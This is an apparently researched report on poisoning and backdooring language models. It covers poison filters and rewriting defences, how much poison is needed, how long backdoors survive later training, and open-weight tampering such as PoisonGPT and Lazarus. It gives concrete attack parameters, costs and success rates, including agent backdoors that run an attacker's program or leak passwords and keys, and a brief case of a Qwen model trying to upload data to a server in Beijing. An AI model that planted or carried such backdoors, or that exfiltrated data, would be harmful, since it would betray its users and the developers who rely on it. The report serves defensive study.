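Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, an attacker has placed 10,000 poisoned ones in it, and any 250 of them would create a working backdoor. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents leaves 1,000, four times as many as the attacker needs. To leave fewer than 250, the filter has to catch more than 97.5%, or more than 99.75% if the attacker starts with 100,000.

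Real classifiers can approach these levels for a well-defined subject, but they also discard many unrelated documents. *DETER* (2026) reports an attempt to remove medical text from a corpus. At the setting that best balanced misses against false alarms, 15% of the medical documents stayed in. In the example above, that would leave 1,500 poisoned documents. The filter could remove 99% of the medical documents by discarding a fifth of the whole corpus, but fewer than half of the discarded documents were medical. At 99% recall, only 100 poisoned documents would remain, well below 250, but an attacker could bring the number back up to 250 by planting 25,000 documents instead of 10,000.

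Other studies found similar trade-offs. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a keyword filter meant to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the researchers thought such a crude method was probably unsuitable for commercial training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a second classifier reviews the documents that a list of forbidden terms has flagged. This kept more harmless documents but also let more of the unwanted ones through.

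Some of the waste comes from discarding whole documents because of a few lines. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that only about half the tokens in documents classified as medical were medical. Filtering individual tokens avoids this waste, and could remove a planted comment while keeping the rest of the article, provided the filter recognised the comment as poison.

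Poisoned text is harder to recognise than medical text. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, and a developer can collect thousands of examples to train a classifier. A developer looking for poisoned text doesn't know the attacker's trigger or aim and may have no examples.

*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter designed to catch poison in pictures with captions. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples. Three rival filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poison on average. If a text filter performed as well as TraceGuard, it would leave 160 poisoned documents in the example and discard about 54 million clean ones. Developers could accept that loss, given how much they throw away already. But the discarded pile would hold about 5,500 clean documents for each poisoned one, so nobody could look through it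 to learn what the attacker was doing. TraceGuard's averages also come from attacks that researchers already knew how to build.

Even an imperfect filter forces an attacker to plant more text. Adding a filter that catches 99% of planted comments to the stages that Graf and colleagues measured would increase the number of comments needed from about 6,300 to 630,000. That would probably deter a hobbyist, but it might not deter a state with a network of automated accounts.

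### Screening by another model

A developer could also use a language model to screen each document and remove anything suspicious. A model can catch a false claim or a strange instruction that a rule about punctuation would miss, but the results so far are mixed. Zhang and colleagues had six language models and three human checkers look for errors in Poison Fountain's output, using the same instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the humans agreed with one another at 0.92, while the models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

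*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested similar screening on fine-tuning examples contributed by members of the public. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, but they were well written, on topic and free of harmful content. The researchers tried a language model as judge and three programs that look for unusual text, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

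The hardest test is in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told a model to adore a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it, and trained other models on the rest. The remaining answers were ordinary, such as a temperature conversion or the name of a novelist, yet the models trained on them often named the United Kingdom when asked for a favourite.

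Draganov and colleagues then told a judge model the attack's target and method and showed it examples, but it still flagged no more than 5.8% of the poisoned answers, about as many as one would expect from false alarms. By contrast, an ordinary judge with no inside information caught every poisoned example of a conventional backdoor that used an odd word as its trigger. None of the 11 defences they tried, all applied to the data before training, reliably stopped the new attack.

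This result is less alarming for pretraining than it sounds, because nearly all the answers in the main experiments were poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Someone leaving comments around the web could never supply most of a pretraining corpus. But a contractor who delivers a complete set of fine-tuning examples could poison nearly all of them, and the developer could inspect them carefully without finding anything wrong.

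### Rewriting documents before training

A developer who can't identify the poison may still be able to damage it. Some developers already have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose because this makes better training data. Rewriting also destroys any poison that depends on exact wording.

Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed their filters. They planted four kinds of poison and had a small commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

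| Kind of poison | What survived rewriting | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish answers after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's words after a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

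Rewriting was very effective against the backdoors because their triggers were meaningless strings, which a good paraphrase leaves out. It did little against planted beliefs because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text, including any false claim. A backdoor triggered by a subject rather than a particular string can survive for the same reason. Draganov and colleagues built one that made a model express fondness for Catholicism when Ronald Reagan was mentioned, and it still worked after another model had paraphrased every answer in the training set.

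*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) measured how rewriting fine-tuning data affects the finished model, using four models of about 1 to 8 billion weights. Without any defence, five kinds of backdoor succeeded 74.6% of the time on average. Plain paraphrasing of the training examples reduced this to 41.0%. The paper's own method reduced it to 30.7% by guiding the rewriting model, for each training example, with similar examples from a collection known to be harmless.

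The guide made more difference when the poison had no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt mixed 2% harmful examples into a dataset to weaken the models' refusals in general. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this training and 72.0% afterwards. Paraphrasing the data first didn't help (73.3%), but the guided method reduced compliance to 33.4%. They also prove mathematically that harmless reference examples raise the chance of a harmless rewrite, but not by how much, so the case for the method rests on these measurements.

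Guided rewriting did not lower the models' average scores on seven standard tests, and in one timed experiment it lengthened the whole process by 38.5%, from under five minutes to six and a half. But to rewrite a pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens, a model would have to generate about that many, and nobody has yet shown that the reductions Halloran and Bhatt found would hold at that scale.

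The developer must also trust the rewriting model, since every document passes through it and a poisoned model could corrupt the entire corpus. Halloran and Bhatt used an "abliterated" model from Hugging Face, one altered so that it would not refuse to process harmful text. That was convenient for an experiment, but a developer worried about poisoning would want to know more about who had altered the model.

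### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in explicitly requiring companies to guard against data poisoning. This requirement applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and policing.

Article 10 requires providers to document where their data came from and how they collected and prepared it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or the pretrained components a system is built on.

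Neither article specifies how much poison a filter must catch, and the evidence on recall suggests that a regulator would struggle to set a meaningful number. Article 10's standard is also poorly suited to some kinds of poison, because a backdoor can be built from documents that contain no factual errors. A provider could clean its data conscientiously and still miss them. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model usually can't examine the pretraining data at all.

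These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). General-purpose chatbots and coding assistants mostly fall outside the high-risk rules. Their developers have separate obligations, including publishing the summaries of training content, and developers of the most capable models must also provide adequate cybersecurity.

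## How much poison is needed and whether its effect lasts

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set that share at 0.1% for most of their experiments, or a billion tokens for every trillion the developer collects. If the assumption were right, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more.

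Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them ordinary chatbot post-training. They tried four kinds of poison. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its whole prompt or comply with a harmful request. The fourth used no trigger and was meant to make it favor one product over a rival or repeat a false claim. Post-training removed the harmful compliance, though the trigger still made many answers incoherent. The gibberish, the repeated prompts and the fourth poison's effects survived.

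The gibberish backdoor still worked when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of tokens. But every model had trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the amount of poison mattered.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training text by giving larger models more text while keeping the number fixed. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations, they planted 100, 250 or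 500 poisoned documents and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers had the models continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so text with a perplexity of 50 is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

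The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poison rate was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-weight model. Their share differed more than twentyfold between the two models, but the outcome hardly changed. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of that length to supply 0.1% of the larger corpus.

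The researchers got similar results with a different payload, a switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, using poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Results differed little whether they started from a version saved a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway or near the end, so more earlier training on clean text did not protect the model.

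Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had minimal effect on the number of poisoned ones they needed. They planted the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The curve they fitted to these results is

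success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, making the dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. Other formulas might fit about as well, so the five is a rough guide. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered far more. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20.

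These experiments provide strong evidence about how easily a model learns a simple backdoor, but much less about how useful the backdoor would be to an attacker. A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish can disrupt a service but cannot be used to steal anything, and Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training.

### Where the share still matters

Diluting a text in more training data does reduce how much of it a model memorises. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times each. With the same number of copies, a model with 8 billion weights memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion.

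A backdoor may resist dilution better than a planted biography because its trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus. Clean text therefore has no examples of normal behavior after the trigger, so training on it may do little to weaken the association. Learning the many other biographies in the corpus, by contrast, may interfere with a planted one.

Share also matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones trained in the same way. They measured the damage as Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law,

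Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*,

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and *C* and *a* change with the size of the model and the length of its training. A fixed number of documents does less and less damage under this law as the corpus grows. That is bad news for the organisers of Poison Fountain, who want this kind of general damage.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a certain first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name and never when it didn't.

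With the poisoned lists alone, the name and the number task always appear together, so training has no way to tell which of them goes with the German-speaking model. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

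Here *L* runs from 0 to 1, and *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. *q*, also from 0 to 1, measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, and *a* and *c* represent the original model's resistance to change. With the illustrative values *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean lists raises *L* to 0.76.

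As *n*꜀ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This would explain why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data, and why a minimum number is needed. In the experiment, about 500 poisoned lists were needed even with 100,000 clean ones. But the clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. When general instructions replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German. The researchers tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier, so the formula is at best suggestive for pretraining.

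### What further clean training removes

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the switch to German slowly became less reliable. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to establish a rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. Wei and colleagues similarly found that a model forgot memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

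Training aimed at the payload weakens a backdoor much faster. After at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30% of the time, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. A developer who doesn't know the payload can't choose examples this well. But refusal training happens to counter one payload that attackers might want, compliance with harmful requests. This may be why that backdoor was the only one of Zhang and colleagues' four that didn't survive post-training. However, Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents study found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning could survive safety training.

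Studies that planted backdoors after pretraining also disagree about whether they last. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 poisoned refusal examples were enough to plant a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, but preference training on clean data deactivated backdoors of this kind. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a more persistent backdoor in coding agents. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples cut its success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Reinforcement learning then failed to reduce it further, and the rates ended at 44% and 55%. An attack designed to persist ended at 81% and 74%.

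Reinforcement learning probably had so little effect because it rewards the agent for finishing ordinary tasks. If the trigger never appears in those tasks, the agent loses no reward for how it would have responded.

### A backdoor that makes an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous payload on fully trained models. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. They then used clean examples, clean preference data and reinforcement learning on clean tasks to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The payload was a command that would fetch and run a program from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can replace that program at any time, the same command could serve many purposes.

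The rare kind of trigger was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The ordinary kind was a type of file path that would turn up naturally on the target's computers, so the victim's own request could set off the backdoor.

The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and ran each one 32 times. Their main measure is the share of prompts on which the command appeared in at least one of the 32 runs. They chose it because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The table also gives the success rate for a single run.

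| Weights | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 | Ordinary trigger, one attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-attempt figures are a better guide to what would happen if one agent met the trigger once. At the largest size, the ordinary trigger would work about half the time and the rare one hardly ever. Repeated attempts also help the attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. With independent attempts, a 1.8% chance on each would give 1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44% over 32 attempts. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a small set of prompts.

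Results also varied widely between training runs. The 51.9% for the middle size is the average of three runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The largest model was more consistent, with all three runs between 87.9% and 96.7%.

Part of the gap between the triggers may come from the test prompts. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up a computer, where downloading and running a program is natural. The researchers tested the rare trigger on unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts, so the poison was responsible for it, but the setup requests may have made poisoned models more likely to produce it.

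### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The form of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. In one version, the poisoned documents were transcripts of conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. In the other, they were ordinary technical writing, such as manuals, forum answers and notes on software changes, which stated as fact that the command goes with the trigger. At the largest size, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger when the poison was technical writing, and on 3.2% when it was transcripts. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

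Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a habit of responding in a certain way, and clean post-training overwrites that habit by showing the model many other responses in similar conversations. A stated rule is more like a piece of knowledge. Post-training teaches the agent to use its tools without contradicting the rule, so the agent can still apply it. The transcripts were also at a disadvantage because the researchers marked the turns of a conversation in formats other than the developer's, which an attacker wouldn't know. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

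This result is a problem for developers who hope to filter out poison. A fake transcript with strange markers is fairly conspicuous, but the more effective documents looked like the technical writing that developers want to keep. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's commands before they run may be more practical.

### When the agent attack gets weak

Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens took roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, using the largest model and the rare trigger. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. With a single attempt per prompt, the rate was 0.07%.

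The backdoor persisted even at this rate, as the researchers emphasise, in the sense that the success rate on the same tasks was 0% without the trigger. But the figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents, twenty times as many, did slightly worse at 0.8%. These two results cannot show how success changes with the amount of poison.

The same paper also tests 250 poisoned documents in five further runs, covering all three model sizes with one or both triggers at each. The finished agents produced the command on 0.0% of prompts, so 250 documents were not enough for this payload, at least in models this small and after full post-training. A larger fixed number might still work for agents, but the main experiment used the same corpus for every model, so it could not show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data.

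### Larger models and planted preferences

The experiment does give clear evidence about model size, because the count and share of poisoned examples were the same for all three models and success rose steeply with the number of weights. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise text from fewer copies. It may also help explain why the count stayed constant in the gibberish experiments, if the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples made up for any dilution.

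Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They estimated how many planted comments survive filtering, and they also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences that differed only in which company they praised.

At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretraining raised the preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model, about 40% of the effect. In the largest, 2.6 points remained, or 14%, and in the next largest only 0.9. The larger models had also seen far more poison because the researchers scaled the corpus with the model, so 0.1% came to about 2.6 million tokens for the smallest and 52 million for the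 largest.

The payloads could account for some of the difference. A hidden command appears only after its trigger, which clean post-training never includes. A preference has no trigger, so training on ordinary conversations can weaken it by changing how a model answers comparison questions in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because the beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights.

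Those beliefs came from more varied poison. Zhang and colleagues used 40 different questions for each of 100 comparisons, and Hu and colleagues spread their rule over thousands of topics and dozens of styles. Graf and colleagues used only 40 handwritten texts per experiment, so each text had to appear about 20,000 times to fill 52 million tokens. A model may almost memorize such texts without forming a general opinion that lasts through fine-tuning, and larger models memorize better.

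The measures also differ, but this doesn't explain why the trends run in opposite directions. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes a weak tendency look large, while comparing two probabilities shows its average strength. However, the agents' single-attempt success rates also rose with size.

Finally, the size ranges barely overlap. Graf and colleagues tested models only up to 1.3 billion weights, and the agent backdoor was still weak at 0.6 billion. Retention might fall with size among very small models and rise among larger ones. Nobody has planted both payloads in the same series of models, so the evidence suggests only that larger models are more vulnerable to triggered backdoors, not necessarily to every kind of poison.

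### Models trained on trillions of tokens

Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues. That is 58 times as much text as the largest model in the gibberish experiments was trained on. The amount of poison an attacker would need at that scale depends heavily on which rule holds.

| Attack | Documents in the experiment | Needed for 15 trillion tokens if the count is constant | Needed if the share is constant |
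|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 in 260 billion tokens | 250 | about 14,400 |
| Command from an agent | about 500,000 in 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | about 75 million |

By the earlier estimate for planted comments, an attacker has to post about 25 for each one that reaches the corpus. The gibberish attack would then take between 6,300 and 365,000 comments, depending on whether the required count or the required share of poisoned documents is constant. An automated campaign might manage either number. The agent attack would take about 13 million comments if the count is constant and 1.9 billion if the share is constant. A state might attempt 13 million, but it could hardly post 1.9 billion unnoticed.

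Even these figures make the attack look easier than it is, because a typical planted comment had only about 37 words, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the agent documents about 200. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, comments would be a slow way to deliver it, and someone who controls whole pages or code repositories would have a large advantage.

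Souly and colleagues found good evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across the model sizes they tested, and there is no obvious reason for this to stop at 13 billion weights. Applying the result to commercial models is still partly a guess, because the researchers mostly used about 20 tokens per weight and never more than 40, while developers now train small models on far more to improve them. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight. Larger models may offset the dilution of the poison because they learn from fewer examples, but training a model of the same size on more text doesn't increase that advantage.

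Commercial post-training is also much more extensive than the training in any of these studies. Hu and colleagues used 200 tasks for reinforcement learning and ran 16 attempts at each in each of 10 rounds, or about 32,000 attempts. Reflection AI ran more than 100 million for Beam. The experiments on coding agents suggest that reinforcement learning leaves a backdoor intact if its trigger never appears during training, but they lasted only 150 steps.

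Developers could test on their own models how much poison is needed and whether its effect lasts. Zhang and colleagues propose planting harmless backdoors at several poison rates in a large training run and checking which ones still work at the end.

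## Tampering with published model weights

An attacker who plants text on the web has to get it past filters and then hope that its effect survives later training. Altering a finished open-weight model avoids both problems, because anyone can download the model, change and test it until the attack works, and upload it again. The attacker then has to get people to use the altered copy.

### From the developer to the user

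Zeng, Severi and colleagues note in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that an agent running on its owner's hardware often uses a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy of a model from a public site such as Hugging Face. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Some uploaders convert a model into the file format that a particular program needs.

An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that changes a model without replacing it. Where the model has a table of weights *W*, the program uses

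*W* + *BA*,

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With 16 columns in *B* and 16 rows in *A*, the adapter needs only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The uploader can publish the adapter separately or add it into *W*, which leaves a file with the same size and structure as the original.

Anyone who carries out one of these steps can tamper with the model, and so can an attacker who takes over the uploader's account. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on tasks, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A user who finds that a copy works well therefore knows little about what else has changed. The developer's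 signature can prove that a copy is unaltered, but even an honestly compressed version will fail that check because it differs from the original.

### PoisonGPT and the three methods

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named the wrong person as the first to walk on the Moon. The company uploaded this version, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of EleutherAI's. According to Zeng and colleagues, it performed normally on standard benchmarks. The edit had the same form as an adapter whose matrix *B* has one column and whose matrix *A* has one row.

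PoisonGPT is an example of direct editing, in which the attacker calculates new values for chosen weights. An attacker can also change the weights by fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples.

The third method hides a malicious program in the files that store the weights, without changing the weights themselves. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions as soon as it opens the file. The hidden program is ordinary malware, so it does its damage regardless of the model's answers, and malware scanners can look for it. A format that stores only numbers prevents this attack, but the numbers themselves can still contain a backdoor.

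### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for Semgrep, tested how easily fine-tuning could corrupt an open-weight model. She first got a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when it was told not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to poison, as they were in Hu and colleagues' experiments on agents. But Digital Trends gives neither the model's name nor a success rate, so her ten examples are hard to compare with the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

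In October, the security company ProjectDiscovery published more detailed results in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*. Its researchers put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion weights, by training an adapter on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned, and merging it into the model. The final training run cost about $8, and the whole experiment cost less than $50. When they ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, the trigger caused it to send the coding project's passwords and keys to the researchers. As in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the model contained only the address of the program that did this, and an attacker could replace that program at any time.

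The backdoor activated on all 50 test requests that contained the trigger, and the model responded correctly to all 50 that didn't. These results are good evidence that the backdoor works, but weaker evidence that it would stay hidden. A model that misfired on 5% of ordinary requests would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50 tests without the trigger (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), and users would soon notice a 5% misfire rate in an agent they used daily.

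Mada, of the security company AISLE, tested this more thoroughly in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada put the same backdoor into five models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion weights. Training took from 14 minutes to a few hours per model, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30. The trigger was a kind of code rather than a fixed phrase. When a model was asked to repair a file from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, it repaired the file correctly but also inserted a harmless marker line.

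Every model inserted the line in all 613 kernel tasks and in none of the 328 others, which included code from other operating systems. A reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the result. However, the test of unfamiliar kernel code was narrower than it looks, because 463 of the kernel tasks came from four files that Mada had kept out of training.

When an adapter comes in a separate file, users can at least see that somebody has changed the model. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes an earlier demonstration, BadSeek, that left no such sign. Its maker required the altered model to have the same number of weights and run on the same code as the original. Training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

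### Changing a small part of the model

Some recent models include a large table of stored values, which they look up using short sequences of tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, this table accounts for about 51 billion of the model's 176 billion weights. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered only the weights that control how the looked-up values enter the rest of the calculation. They retrained 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the total, to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase.

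On 115 harmful requests from one standard test set, the altered model complied with 47.8% when the trigger phrase was present and 0.9% when it was absent. A second copy, trained for a different set of 50 requests, complied with 64.0% with the trigger and none without it. The backdoor slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary factual questions. Without the trigger, the second copy answered 84 of 100 correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

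This payload would be useful to an attacker who wanted a company to test a model, find it safe and put it into service, where the attacker could then switch off its refusals. Someone who just wanted a model that never refuses would not need it, since thousands are already available. The experiment also shows that an integrity check has to cover every part of a model. Fogel and colleagues left the table untouched, so checking only the table and the main weights would not have revealed the tampering. When they compared the whole model with a signed record of the original, the check rejected the altered copy.

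Lazarus, the method that Dimitris Papailiopoulos and other Microsoft researchers published in November, changes far fewer weights. It works on neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer of a model. Neuron *n* takes the model's current internal state *h*, computes a single number *a*ₙ(*h*), and multiplies it by a fixed list of weights **w**ₙ. In the last layer, the sum

*a*₁(*h*) **w**₁ + *a*₂(*h*) **w**₂ + …

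feeds almost directly into the probabilities of the next token. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

Lazarus gives a few dormant neurons new weights. Each one stays close to zero until the trigger has appeared and the attacker's command has reached a certain token, and then makes that token the most likely one. A command of seven tokens therefore needs about seven neurons. Each neuron has three lists of weights, typically with about 4,000 entries each in a model with 8 billion weights, so seven neurons come to roughly 85,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, discovered the central idea on its own in February 2026.

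Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model that operates a computer through typed commands. Although they used only 23 examples to fit the new weights, the model produced the payload in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of more than 2,000 without it. They call a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, "equally vulnerable", but editing six of its neurons succeeded less often, 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

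Most of these figures come from an easier test than a real attack. The researchers gave the edited model the correct earlier tokens of a harmless payload and checked whether it predicted each next one, so an early mistake could not cause later ones. A real command must also be in a format that the victim's agent software accepts. One edit, designed to work across several formats, succeeded 26% and 75% of the time with two agents whose formats it had been fitted to, and 40% of the time with a third.

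Papailiopoulos also tried the attack on a working agent. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes how he changed ten neurons in the NVIDIA model and asked it to repair a server. It behaved normally for three turns, then an error message triggered the model to tell the computer to download and run an outside program. That single run shows that the whole sequence can work, but not how often it does.

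### Attacks found in use

All of these backdoors were demonstrations. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). PoisonGPT's makers built it to make a point, though Mada cites it as proof that such attacks have already happened "in the wild". Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, said of Lazarus that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He still thought the research justified preparation.

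Strange behaviour can raise suspicion without proving that anyone tampered with a model. In 2026 a Qwen model tried to upload data to a server in Beijing, and many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point describes replaying that moment 64 times. Repetition helps because an agent can choose the wrong destination by mistake, and a single log entry would look the same whether the cause was a mistake or a backdoor.

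Criminals upload ordinary malware to model hosting sites. Researchers have found files that steal passwords from the computer that opens them or give an attacker remote control of it, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). The security company JFrog found more than 100 models on Hugging Face that could run code chosen by the uploader. Some uploaders packed their files in a way that broke the site's scanner.

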